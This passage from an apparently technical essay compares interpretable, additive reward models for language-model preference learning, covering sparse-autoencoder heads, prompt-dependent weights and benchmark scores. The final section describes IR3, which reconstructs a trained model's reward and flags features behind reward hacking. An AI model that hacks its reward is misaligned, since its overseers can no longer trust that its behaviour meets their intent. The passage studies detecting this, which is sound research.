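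In one of their tests, they removed a quarter of the range of outputs, for example the highest quarter, from the training data and tested the models on it. An agent optimising a reward faces a similar shift when it finds outcomes better than any in the comparisons. In regression, explainable boosting, symbolic regression and the other GAM still ranked highest, while polynomial regression, which had shared second place, fell in rank. But rankings don't show how much accuracy each method lost.

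Billa and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how nearly linear it is, which method would do better on it. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but rarely in classification. Since preference learning is a kind of classification, a designer probably has to measure a first-order reward's loss of accuracy on the actual comparisons instead of relying on someone else's results.

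### Rewards for text

A written answer has no ready-made features like a robot's speed, so someone has to create features for the reward to add up. Researchers have tried scores from human or AI judges, concepts that a network learns from labels, and features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

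*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* puts a linear head on such features, so each active feature contributes its strength times a fixed weight to the reward. It compares this model with other reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers better answers in areas such as factuality, maths and safety.

| Reward model | How it produces the score | Parameters | Score |
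|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Ordinary neural reward | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | Weighted sum of 19 judged attributes | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| Autoencoder, large | Linear head on sparse features | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| Autoencoder, medium | Linear head on sparse features | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| Autoencoder, small | Linear head on sparse features | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

The large autoencoder model scored higher than Skywork with fewer parameters, so a linear head on learned features doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the Skywork and ArmoRM scores come from the public leaderboard rather than matched training runs, so differences in training data or method could explain gaps of this size in either direction. In a more controlled test, replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. The pretrained features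 therefore helped, although this doesn't show how an ordinary head on the same network would have done.

The measured gap in accuracy also depends on the benchmark. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested Skywork and ArmoRM on a small set of hand-picked comparisons, where Skywork got 93.5% right and ArmoRM 94.2%. The five-point gap on RewardBench 2 doesn't appear on these easier comparisons.

Readable features can also supplement a neural reward. Oprea and Bâra added four to language models learning preferences: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. All four features come from text the models already received, so the improvement suggests that the original models were not using it well. The new reward is not additive, because it includes interactions between the features and the network's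 representation of the text.

#### A sum of learned features

A linear head makes the last step of the calculation easy to read, but its features may depend on anything in the text. For example, one baseline in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, a 2026 paper on how AI judges choose between answers, adds up 32 learned concepts. A neural network computes each concept from 6,144 numbers that describe the prompt, the answer and how they relate, so the reward is a sum of terms that a person couldn't measure in the text.

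In the autoencoder reward, a language model names each feature after looking at passages that activate it. It named one feature "ethical considerations", but one of the example passages only offers to answer further questions. An auditor who trusted the name would think the reward favours ethics, when it may partly favour polite endings. The training procedure also keeps the autoencoder fixed while continuing to train the layers that feed into it, so a feature's meaning may change.

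The autoencoder also has far more features than the 29 components of the intensive-care reward. The number of features is 16 times the width of the language model, so a model with a width of 4,096 has 65,536 features. Up to 192 of them can be active for one answer, and a reader can check the largest few.

Nadaf's experiments show that a reward model's score can be an exact sum of contributions that don't predict how much each part affects the score. The final score of a typical language-model reward is the sum of contributions from its layers. Nadaf calculated the contribution of 64 parts of each model, then tested each part's effect by replacing its activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the other answer. The rank correlation between contributions and effects, which would be 1 if the predictions were perfect, averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork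 comparison, the largest contribution came from the last layer and the largest effect from the first.

Later layers take the output of earlier ones as their input, so changing an early part also changes the terms that come after it. In a first-order reward over measured features, changing the crowding can't alter the speed component. Nadaf made only three comparisons per model, and tested layers rather than autoencoder features, so the exact correlations don't carry over. But the same experiment, changing the text and seeing whether only the expected terms change, would be a good check on any reward that adds up learned features.

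#### Weights that depend on the prompt

In language-model training, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. If a reward is a function of the prompt plus a function of the answer, the prompt's contribution is the same for both answers and cancels. The reward therefore ranks any two answers in the same order for every prompt. For example, if it scores long answers higher, it does so for both essays and simple factual questions.

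Laguna and colleagues avoid this by letting the weights depend on the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer, their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ scores one of ten concepts, such as correctness or verbosity, and a network chooses its weight $w_k$. Suppose verbosity has a weight of +1 when the prompt asks for an essay and −1 when it asks for a date. One extra point of verbosity then adds 1 to the reward for the essay and subtracts 1 for the date. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between speed and crowding.

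ArmoRM also sets its weights according to the prompt. For a single prompt, a reader can list the weights and see how they combine the attribute scores. But the weights may change with the next prompt, and the network that sets them is as hard to interpret as any other. A designer could limit this variation by sorting prompts into, say, five kinds and giving each kind its own fixed weights. The reader would then have 50 weights to check, and the designer could measure how much less accurate the model is than one whose weights vary freely.

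Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which concept labels to collect and found about the same preference accuracy for all of them. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using concepts instead of an ordinary neural reward. They also found that when a language model had probably seen the preference data before, its representations of the concepts were strongly correlated, and extra concept labels didn't improve performance. Such correlation is a form of concurvity, so a good score is weak evidence that the weights are meaningful.

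#### Splitting a neural reward after training

A designer can also keep the neural reward and use a sum only to explain it. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward a language model was trained on by comparing its answers before and after training. The reconstructed reward is a neural network with a linear last step. They train a sparse autoencoder on the input to that step, which lets them write the reward as an approximate sum of feature contributions. They identify features behind reward hacking by their unusually large contributions to known examples of it, and report over 90% precision.

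They also trained new policies on the reconstructed reward, and these won about half of their comparisons with the original model, within two percentage points. This is the kind of evidence needed for the fourth measurement, but the comparison tests the neural reward rather than the sum that explains it.

If the designer uses the sum only for auditing, the agent's reward loses no accuracy, but the audit may miss a fault in the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Beigi and colleagues propose some repairs that instead train the model on the sum after removing the suspicious features. The agent then optimises a different function from the one they tested, so the designer has to measure the new function's accuracy and evaluate the resulting policy again.
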